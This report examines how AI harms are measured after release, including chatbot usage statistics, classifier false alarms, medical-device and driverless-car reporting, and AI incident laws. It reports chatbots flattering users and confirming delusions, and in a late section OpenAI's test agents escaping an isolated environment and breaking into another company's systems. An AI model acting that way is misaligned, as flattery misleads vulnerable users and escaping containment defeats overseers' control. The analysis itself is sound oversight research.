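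The mileage for 2025 is uncertain. The researchers estimated it from the total for Waymo, the largest operator, by assuming that Waymo drove about 58% of all driverless miles. That figure is the average of Waymo's share of miles in an industry estimate (49%) and its share of crash reports (68%). Using crash reports to estimate mileage is questionable, since a safer company would have a smaller share of crashes than of miles. But the crash rate would have fallen with either share, to about 4.4 crashes per million miles at 49% and 7.5 at 68%. Some crashes also appear in more than one report, but this would affect the trend only if duplicates became more or less common.

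Mengesha and colleagues could not estimate the trends well enough to classify them for three other questions, on cyberattacks against large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition, and deepfake investment scams. Cyberattacks and scams are especially hard to measure because many victims do not report them and nobody records most failed attempts.

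## Usage data held by AI companies

Companies that run chatbots hold the conversations, so they can count how often people use the chatbots and for what, while outside researchers have to estimate. A company can work out, for example, what share of conversations contain a suicidal message or a delusion that the chatbot encouraged. No staff could read enough conversations to do this by hand, so companies use language models to read and sort them.

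### How conversations become statistics

Anthropic does this with Clio, a tool that Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used Clio to look for conversations in which Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, might undermine people's judgement. They took a random sample of about 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer service, from 12 to 19 December 2025.

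A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with almost no bearing on the question, such as purely technical work. It also removed those in which the user showed malicious intent, because the researchers did not think Claude should empower such users. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" for each kind of problem, following written definitions. The published rates come from counting these ratings.

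A rating gives little detail about what happened in a conversation, so Opus also wrote a short structured description of how the user and Claude had behaved. Software turned each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then sorted the descriptions into groups. It starts with a chosen number of provisional centres, assigns each description to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. This sorted 7,200 conversations about distorted beliefs into 132 groups, averaging about 55 conversations each.

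Clio removes identifying detail at the end. A language model summarises each group, using illustrative phrases instead of quotations, and the researchers read the summaries instead of the conversations. This protects users, but it means the researchers see the evidence only through two layers of machine writing. Sharma and colleagues noticed during development that the summaries did not always match the transcripts.

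On a set of conversations that humans had also rated, more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human rating. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for conversations that humans rated "none", "mild" or "moderate", and would fail only on the severe cases, which matter most. In a test, the first filter kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem, so roughly a tenth never reached the larger model. Because a Claude model was rating conversations with Claude, both models may also wrongly accept the same belief.

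### Disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might persuade them that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might pressure them into ranking economic needs above wildlife, which they would not otherwise do. Or they might submit a public comment that the chatbot drafted at their request and that misstates their view.

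Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so they measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could disempower the person. They compare it to a visit to a doctor, who controls the patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness. This creates the potential for disempowerment even if the doctor does everything right.

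| Kind of potential | What "severe" means | Severe cases | Moderate or severe conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or presents made-up information | 1 in 1,300 | 7,200 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically hands moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | 7,883 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 13,172 |

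The severe rates come from Anthropic's summary of the research. Action distortion is the rarest of the three problems when only severe cases count, but the most common when moderate cases count too.

Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The most common mechanism was flattery. Claude told users they were right about spies, stalkers or their own divine mission, sometimes with words such as "CONFIRMED". It rarely invented claims outright. Users usually asked for these responses and seldom argued with them.

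The risk also varied by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on who uses Claude, and it would fall if many more programmers signed up, even if the risk in conversations about relationships stayed the same.

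Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations, and disempowerment potential was more common in those conversations. This may be because vulnerable people are easier to mislead. But Opus assigned both ratings from the same transcript, so a distressing conversation could have raised both.

### Advice that users acted on

Sharma and colleagues call disempowerment "actualized" when the user appeared to have acted on what Claude said. They found actualized reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actualized action distortion in 0.018%, or roughly 720 and 270 conversations in the sample. In the reality distortion cases, people cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most kept the beliefs they had acted on. In the action distortion cases, people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted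 and regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

The researchers think these rates are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never come back to say so. This may also be why they detected no actualised value judgement distortion in the sample. However, rating errors could make the rates too high, since at such low rates a few wrongly flagged conversations in every ten thousand could account for most of the total. A user who regrets sending a message Claude wrote might have sent a worse one without Claude's help.

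Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share of thumbs-up was above average in conversations with moderate or severe potential to lead users to a false belief, and also in those with the same potential to lead them to a value judgement or a plan that was not their own. The share was well below average where users appeared to have acted on such a judgement or plan, but still above average where they appeared to have adopted a false belief.

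Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers recognised the cases. They counted expressions of regret among the signs of an actualised action, and people who say they regret following advice are unlikely to rate it highly. The signs of an actualised belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from satisfied users. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious reply. Still, the first finding doesn't depend on these signs, and it is a problem for any company that trains on user approval, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update.

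Sharma and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's own training had this problem. Companies train chatbots using preference models, which score responses by how much people are expected to like them. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude, generated up to 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as replies picked without the model. Using the preference model therefore did not noticeably raise or lower the rate of disempowering replies, whereas using raw thumbs-up ratings might have raised it.

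Moderate or severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. The researchers had to use rated conversations to look back because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. Relying on ratings makes the trend hard to interpret, as with the trend in Reddit posts, because complaints dwindle as models make fewer basic mistakes, and emotional conversations become a larger share of the ratings. The rise also appeared within the riskiest topics when each was examined separately, so a shift in subject matter can't fully explain it. It roughly coincided with the release of two new models, but it was too gradual for the release alone to explain it.

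### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated the share of users who showed possible signs of severe distress or heavy emotional attachment in a given week. The last column of the table assumes 800 million weekly users, about the number ChatGPT had at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users a week |
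|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people twice. For suicide, the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

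A weekly figure doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. If the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly share would also be 0.15%. If they were different people each week, it would approach 52 × 0.15%, or 7.8%. OpenAI could measure the yearly share by following accounts over time, but the post gives only the weekly share.

OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis or mania can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 0.076% for severe reality distortion, because OpenAI's figure is a share of users and describes their symptoms, while Anthropic's is a share of conversations and describes what the chatbot did. If Claude's users averaged ten conversations a week, and each severe conversation involved a different person, 0.076% of conversations would mean about 0.76% of users.

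OpenAI's percentages do not measure harm done by ChatGPT. As the company points out, emotional distress exists in every society, so a service with hundreds of millions of users will have some who are suicidal. ChatGPT may have saved some of their lives by referring them to a helpline.

OpenAI also estimated that, in actual use, an updated version of GPT-5 gave 65% fewer responses that fell short of its guidelines on suicide and mental health, and about 80% fewer that fell short on emotional reliance. It did not publish the starting rates, so the 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% of responses to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. The first would have benefited ten times as many people. OpenAI wrote the guidelines itself, with clinicians' help. When clinicians judged individual responses, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

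OpenAI warned that its methods would change and that later figures might not be comparable. The figures it has released since then are for different quantities. In a later post about recognising context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI again measures the model's answers, reporting that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others.

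In October 2026 OpenAI published its first report on teenage users. Teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). An average can't show how the heaviest users, the ones parents worry about, are doing.

According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news article based on Reuters, OpenAI stated in the same report that almost half of teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break paused or ended the conversation within five minutes. OpenAI presented this as a sign that its measures work, but many of these teenagers might have stopped anyway. OpenAI could test this by randomly withholding the reminder from some teenagers who were due to see it. If 45% of them also stopped within five minutes, the reminder would have had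 very little effect.

### False alarms when the problem is rare

OpenAI compares its task to screening for a rare disease, in which even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. The same arithmetic applies to conversations. Suppose that severe reality distortion really occurs in 1 in 1,300 conversations. A classifier, a model that sorts conversations into categories, has a sensitivity of 90%, so it catches nine in ten of these. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of all other conversations, which is its false-positive rate. In 1.3 million conversations, the results would be:

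| | Severe | Not severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 1,299 | 2,199 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 1,297,701 | 1,297,801 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,299,000 | 1,300,000 |

Only 900 of the 2,199 flagged conversations (41%) are correctly flagged. A company that published the share of conversations flagged would report 1 in 591, more than twice the true rate.

False alarms also hide progress. If a better model halved the number of severe conversations to 500, the classifier would catch 450 of them and still raise about 1,300 false alarms. Flagged conversations would fall by only 20%, and an observer might conclude that the improvement had mostly failed.

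An analyst who knows the classifier's error rates can correct for them. If r is the share of conversations flagged, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, then r = sp + f(1 − p), where p is the true rate. Solving for p gives

p = (r − f)/(s − f)

Sharma and colleagues rated 0.076% of conversations as severe for reality distortion. Their false-positive rate can't have been much higher than that, because false positives alone would then have produced more flags than they found. But small differences in the rate below 0.076% greatly change the share of flagged conversations that are real cases. The next table assumes a sensitivity of 90%.

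| False-positive rate | True rate implied by 0.076% flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,200 | 100% |
| 0.01% | 1 in 1,400 | 87% |
| 0.05% | 1 in 3,500 | 34% |

To confirm a false-positive rate below 0.01%, by the rule of three, reviewers would have to check 30,000 harmless conversations and find that the classifier had flagged none of them. Checking the flags takes much less reading. With 200 flagged conversations chosen at random, reviewers could estimate the share of correct flags to within about seven percentage points. But that sample would not include any cases the classifier missed. In the example above, 1 in 13,000 unflagged conversations is severe, so a reviewer would have to read about 13,000 of them to expect to find one.

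Real classifiers make stranger mistakes than this arithmetic suggests. Sharma and colleagues looked for "authority projection", in which users treat Claude as a master or guru. Among the 539 flagged conversations they grouped, the second most common pattern was the reverse, with users ordering Claude to call them "Master". Some of the flagged text was computer code with comments such as "Problem solved, my master". A percentage alone would have hidden these errors, which the researchers found only by summarising the flagged conversations.

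Counting users instead of conversations or messages makes false alarms more frequent. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000, and a company counts every user with at least one flagged message. Someone who sends 100 messages a week would have a 0.1% chance of a false flag that week, not far below the 0.15% of users that OpenAI reported for suicidal planning. Heavy users would be flagged most often, even if they were no more distressed than other users.

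An analyst compiling statistics can tolerate many false alarms if their rate is known, but a false alert about a particular child can frighten a family for no reason. ChatGPT's teen mode, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, is meant to notify parents of dangerous conversations, so it has to avoid such alerts while still catching real crises. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes an outside test of whether it catches them, using planted conversations. Testers working for Common Sense Media, an American children's charity, explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and received no alerts.

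If the accounts were a fair test, a system that caught more than about a fifth of such cases would probably have sent at least one alert. OpenAI disputes that the test was fair. According to 凤凰网, its spokesperson told Reuters that linking a parent's account can take several hours, and that most of the tests may have finished before then. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI could settle the dispute by publishing when each test account became active. The result would still apply only to the alerts, which may use a stricter threshold than the classifiers behind OpenAI's published percentages.

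### What the records leave out

Company records leave out non-users and stop when the user closes the chat. A person who stops writing may have recovered, switched to another chatbot, lost interest or died, and the log looks the same in each case. The disempowerment study was narrower still, because privacy rules limited it to one conversation at a time. A delusion that grew over a month of separate chats would appear as unrelated conversations, some of which might look harmless alone. Anthropic suggests adding interviews with users, studies that span several conversations, and randomised trials.

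Companies also decide what to count. Sharma and colleagues do not treat losing a skill as disempowering unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. By this definition, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no worse off. That definition is reasonable for their question, but a study of whether students are forgetting how to write would need a different one. Each company can also revise its categories at any time. If OpenAI narrowed its definition of emotional reliance next year, the percentage would fall even though ChatGPT's users were just as attached. Publishing the classifier's instructions helps because outsiders can then apply the old definition to new conversations. Sharma and colleagues have published theirs so that other companies can use them.

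Many conversations never enter these records. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where no company logs the conversations. Sharma and colleagues' sample also excludes everything outside Claude's consumer service, such as companion apps that other firms build on Anthropic's models. These gaps affect trends as well as totals. If OpenAI makes ChatGPT less willing to play a lover, some users will take the role-play to a model that nobody monitors. OpenAI's figures would then overstate any improvement in users' lives.

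### Who reads the conversations

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, when the sycophantic model was in use, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law requires, material on child exploitation. OpenAI later explained in *Helping people when they need it most* that when users are planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to a small team, which can ban accounts.

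That team seems to be overwhelmed. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search through millions of messages and can't keep up. OpenAI's percentages suggest that people alone could not do this work. If 0.05% of 2.5 billion daily messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, that is 1.25 million messages a day. At 30 seconds each, reading them would take about 1,300 people working eight-hour days, before anyone looked for violence or psychosis.

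*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes in full, and rate the replies to help OpenAI improve its models. Part of their job is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. They don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it admits that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

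People already read some of the conversations, so the privacy argument against checking harm statistics is weaker than it looks. Privacy is still a concern, though. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their chats. In the European Union, the company that collects the data must inform users, under a 2025 ruling by the EU's top court cited in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026).

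Companies are also using AI to find failures that nobody had thought to define. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes AI judges that read millions of conversations in many languages, explain what went wrong and estimate the effect on the user. Users had complained about some of the problems the judges found. Other problems showed only in a change of tone, and some seemed imperceptible to the users. Such a judge might have detected ChatGPT's flattery before users posted screenshots of it. But the judges can estimate the effect on users only from the text, and the faults that no user noticed are the hardest to confirm.

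Outside evaluators have gained more access to AI companies, but mostly to study something other than how users fare. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from the nonprofit evaluator METR, describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed whether AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. That is the right evidence for this assessment, but it doesn't show how the models affect users.

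Independent evaluators gained closer access later in the year. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and that Anthropic could require narrow redactions in their reports but not veto them. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named four organisations, including METR, that would each work inside the company within an agreed scope. It is unclear whether either arrangement extends to users' conversations. To check a figure such as OpenAI's 0.15%, an evaluator would need to read a random sample of the conversations the classifier flagged, and a much larger sample of those it did not.

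## Reporting and surveillance required by law

AI companies mostly decide for themselves which figures about their users to publish, but the law requires makers of medicines, medical devices and driverless cars to report certain harms. Some health regulators can also search medical records for harms that nobody has reported. Similar reporting duties for general-purpose AI are new and cover a much narrower set of events.

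### How drug regulators find harms

In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that its maker had never tested for safety. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) traces modern drug surveillance to this disaster. A law passed in 1938 made manufacturers provide evidence of safety before selling a drug, and amendments in 1962 made them report adverse reactions afterwards. Manufacturers now have 15 days to tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a reaction that is both serious and unexpected. Doctors and patients can also report reactions but don't have to. The FDA's analysts screen the combined reports for side effects that appear disproportionately often.

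The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, caused heart attacks. Heart attacks are common among the older people who take painkillers for arthritis, so a doctor had little reason to blame the drug for any particular one.

The FDA approved rofecoxib in May 1999. The VIGOR trial, published in November 2000, compared it with naproxen, an older painkiller, in 8,076 patients. Heart attacks occurred in 0.4% of those taking rofecoxib and 0.1% of those taking naproxen. Merck, which made rofecoxib, argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart, and the trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group. A later trial, APPROVe, compared rofecoxib with a placebo to test whether it prevented growths in the bowel. Of 1,287 patients on rofecoxib, 46 had a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004,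 more than five years after its approval.

Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005), writing in *The Lancet*, found similar evidence in linked health records from Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health system that can match a patient's prescriptions to later illnesses. Among 1.4 million people who had taken painkillers of this general type, they found 8,143 cases of serious heart disease. The odds were 59% higher for people taking rofecoxib than for people taking celecoxib, a similar drug. Celecoxib users made a better control group than people taking nothing because, like rofecoxib users, they had pain that a doctor had recently chosen to treat with a new drug. The researchers estimated that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases in the United States, a figure they could not have obtained by counting voluntary reports.

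In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system for searching such records routinely. In this system, called Sentinel, insurers and health-care organisations keep their own data in a common format, run the FDA's analyses on their own computers and send back summary results. Gailmard and colleagues note that Sentinel began with a narrow set of events and expanded as it matured. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a similar system for vaccines, applies sequential tests to records as they arrive. An equivalent for chatbots would have to link people's conversations or hours of use to their medical records, and different organisations hold these two kinds of data.

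### Adverse events and recalls for AI medical devices

Software that reads scans or warns of falling blood pressure usually counts as a medical device in the United States. Its manufacturer must tell the FDA within 30 days about a death or serious injury that the device may have caused, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. Urgent cases must be reported within five working days. Hospitals must also report deaths, and anyone else may report voluntarily.

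These rules suit obvious failures, such as a pump that stops working. A program that misses a tumour may be working as its maker described, since nobody expects it to find every tumour. The FDA will learn of the miss only if someone later discovers the tumour, remembers that software read the earlier scan, and decides that the software was at fault, even though a doctor also looked at the scan and signed the report.

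In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues examined 429 FDA reports on devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have played a part in 108 of them (25%). Another 148 reports (34%) contained too little information to tell, so the true share could be from a quarter to about 60%. Many of these devices combine AI with ordinary hardware, and a report that a screen went blank gives no information about the algorithm.

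A larger review, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), covered the reports on about 950 devices and concluded that the FDA's system was not adequate for assessing their safety. One reason is that the reporting form does not suit the ways AI fails. For example, a model can lose accuracy gradually because a hospital's patients differ from those in its training data, which leaves no single date or patient to report.

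Recalls are a little more informative, because a company has to name the fault it is correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them were recalled, 182 times in total, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common cause was errors in diagnosis or measurement. The early recalls suggest that testing before release missed faults that soon appeared in ordinary use.

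A device with no recalls may still be unsafe, because it may have few users or nobody may be checking its output. Publicly traded companies made about half the devices and accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, which could reflect commercial pressure to launch early, wider use of their products, or better systems for noticing faults. To separate these explanations, analysts would need to know how many patients each device had assessed, but the reporting rules don't require manufacturers to supply that number.

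### Driverless cars and the human benchmark

Crashes involving driverless cars are better recorded. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Gailmard and colleagues describe an original deadline of one day for serious crashes, which NHTSA lengthened to five days in June 2025. Companies must report a crash regardless of who was to blame, and NHTSA publishes the data. The federal order does not require companies to report their mileage, but California does, and Waymo publishes its total voluntarily.

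To judge a crash rate, analysts need something to compare it with. No city has randomly assigned journeys to human and automated drivers, so researchers use a human benchmark, which is the rate at which ordinary drivers crash under conditions as similar as possible:

reduction in crashes = 1 − (Waymo's crashes ÷ Waymo's miles) / (human crashes ÷ human miles)

Mandatory reports supply only the first of these four numbers. The company provides its own mileage, police record crashes by human drivers, and road authorities estimate how far people drive.

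Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) made this calculation in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The paper covers all of Waymo's driving without a human at the wheel up to January 2025, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers matched the human benchmark to Waymo's driving by vehicle type, road type and location.

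Crashes between vehicles at intersections showed the largest total reduction. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer of these crashes with a reported injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer in which an airbag inflated (76% to 98%). Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less common, and crashes of all kinds with a suspected serious injury were 85% less common. The researchers, who all worked for Waymo, divided crashes into 11 types and found none in which Waymo did significantly worse than people. Outsiders can check the crashes against NHTSA's public data, but they have to trust the company's figure for miles outside California.

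The choice of roads can reverse such a result. Suppose people crash four times per million miles on city streets and once per million miles on freeways, and do half their driving on each. Their overall rate is 2.5 crashes per million miles. A driverless fleet that stays on city streets and crashes three times per million miles would look 20% worse than people, although it is 25% safer on the streets it uses. Kusano and colleagues avoided this error by leaving freeways out of the benchmark. Their results therefore don't cover freeways, which Waymo opened to passengers in November 2025.

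A driverless-car company must report minor collisions that two human drivers would often settle between themselves. NHTSA estimates that the police have no report of 60% of human crashes that only damage property, or of about 32% of those that injure someone. Comparing every reported Waymo collision with police records would therefore be unfair to Waymo. Researchers can correct for the missing crashes, but the result then depends on the correction. If the police record two human injury crashes per million miles and a driverless fleet has one, the reduction is 50%. If the police miss 32% of human injury crashes, the true human rate is 2/0.68, or 2.94, and the reduction becomes 66%. The 32% is a national estimate and may be wrong for San Francisco, so the corrected figure could be too high or too low. Crashes that inflate an airbag seldom go unrecorded, so the large reduction in those crashes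 is better evidence that Waymo's advantage is real.

Weather is harder to match. Using human drivers from the same cities accounts for climate, but a company can suspend its service during a storm while some people still have to drive, and the benchmark includes their crashes.

Even a perfectly matched benchmark shows only how Waymo compares with the average driver. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and people in old cars with poor brakes. It is a better comparison for a city deciding whether to let driverless cars replace ordinary traffic than for a passenger who might otherwise take a bus or a taxi with a sober professional driver.

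The study also covers too few miles to compare deaths. About 1.3 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so we would expect human drivers to have fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles. Serious injuries are the nearest available substitute, and an 85% reduction in them makes a higher death rate unlikely but does not rule it out.

### Duties on general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act sets the broadest duties for AI after release. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its life, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. California and New York have laws for companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier developers.

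| | What companies must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | August 2026 in the original Act |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
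| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, under California's definition | 72 hours | January 2027 |

The European dates in the table may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

A general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system under the Act. Its maker comes under separate rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, these rules have required providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules a year later. A code of practice sets the same deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days, and adds one of 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*,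 neither the code nor the Commission's guidelines are binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The European definition includes harm that a system causes "indirectly", so it could cover a suicide that followed months of conversation with a chatbot. But Article 73 requires the provider to report only once it finds a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A company with a legal interest in the answer would have to decide within days whether the chatbot was linked to the death, the same kind of question that psychiatrists could not settle in Ms. A's case.

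California's definition is narrower. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, a critical safety incident must be one of four things:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
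- A model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The law calls an event "catastrophic" only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. Deception is the only kind of incident that counts even if no harm occurs.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. The amendments brought the law closer to California's and gave New York's Department of Financial Services the power to write detailed rules and enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary, gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date. New York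 sets a shorter reporting deadline than California. Its duty to report also applies when a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, whereas California's applies only once one has definitely taken place, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). That difference could matter more than the shorter deadline, because a company that is still investigating can say that it has not yet discovered an incident.

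### An incident below the threshold

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped an isolated computing environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) ask whether OpenAI had to report this under the laws of California, New York or Illinois, which all use the same definition of a reportable incident. Nobody was hurt, so the three categories that require harm did not apply, and only deception remained. The agents had got around OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this or had merely used every available means to complete their task. It was even harder to argue that a break-in with limited damage showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

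At a California legislative hearing in August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson added that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company. The public learned about the incident because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

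Arnold and Llerena object that these laws require a company to report only if a model was deceptive or had become more dangerous, which is what an investigation should establish after the report. They would have companies report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields, or that show a failure of safeguards. The officials' view also has some merit, because an emergency office that received reports of every security lapse at every AI company might struggle to pick out the few that threatened lives, although the Hugging Face break-in would have stood out even among that many reports.

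Most of the harms in earlier sections fall even further below the threshold for a critical safety incident, including the flattery in the GPT-4o update and Allan Brooks's three weeks of paranoia. Another Californian law, SB 243 of 2025, comes closer to covering such cases. From July 2027 it requires companies that run companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to a crisis service. The reports will not show how many users or conversations there were, or what happened to the people referred. A company could also report more referrals than another because its chatbot recognised more crises.

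### Looking for the duties in recorded incidents

If duties to monitor and report were working, incident reports should contain evidence of it. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for this evidence in the AI Incident Database. They kept 480 of its 1,365 entries, all from 2020 to 2026, and left out deliberate misuse, scams and copyright disputes. They searched the reports for keywords and other signs that a company had monitored its system, notified an authority or taken the product out of use. They compared the results with the AI Act, the EU's data-protection law (GDPR) and a voluntary framework from NIST.

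| What they looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Monitoring after release (AI Act, Article 72) | No evidence in 77.1% of incidents |
| Serious-incident reporting (AI Act, Article 73) | No evidence in 82.9% of applicable incidents |
| Recall, suspension or removal (NIST) | Some evidence in 57.5% |
| Data-protection impact assessment (GDPR) | Evidence in 0.4% |

The companies' own monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts revealed the rest. Companies often withdrew a system, but usually after the harm had become public.

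These figures don't show that companies broke the law. Nearly all the incidents happened before the AI Act's duties could apply, since the Act dates from 2024 and Articles 72 and 73 were set to apply from August 2026. NIST's framework is voluntary, so failing to follow it is not a breach. News articles also rarely mention whether a company sent a confidential report to a regulator or completed an impact assessment, and the researchers say that missing evidence may reflect a gap in the public record. They could not reach a verdict on 92.2% of the 219 incidents to which the GDPR applied.

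Mumtaz and colleagues attach most weight to a different result. They rated 87.5% of cases as at least partly compliant with Article 72 when the company had detected the incident itself, compared with 5.3% when somebody else had. They caution that well-run companies may be better at both detection and compliance. A more basic problem is that how an incident came to light was one of the two things they used to judge compliance with Article 72. An incident caught by a company's monitoring is almost by definition evidence of monitoring, so the gap was largely a result of how they coded the cases. The comparison using NIST's broader framework, 95.8% against 58.1%, is less circular, but that framework also includes monitoring.

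The study is more useful as a measure of what outsiders can see. Someone who relies on public accounts usually can't tell whether a company was monitoring its system, whether it told a regulator, or what it learned.

### Who gets to read the reports

Drug and device reports are useful partly because they are public. The studies of AI medical devices cited above were possible because the FDA publishes its data, and Waymo's critics can check its crashes because NHTSA does too. In aviation, NASA runs a confidential reporting system for the regulator. Pilots who use it receive some protection from punishment, and anyone can read the anonymised accounts.

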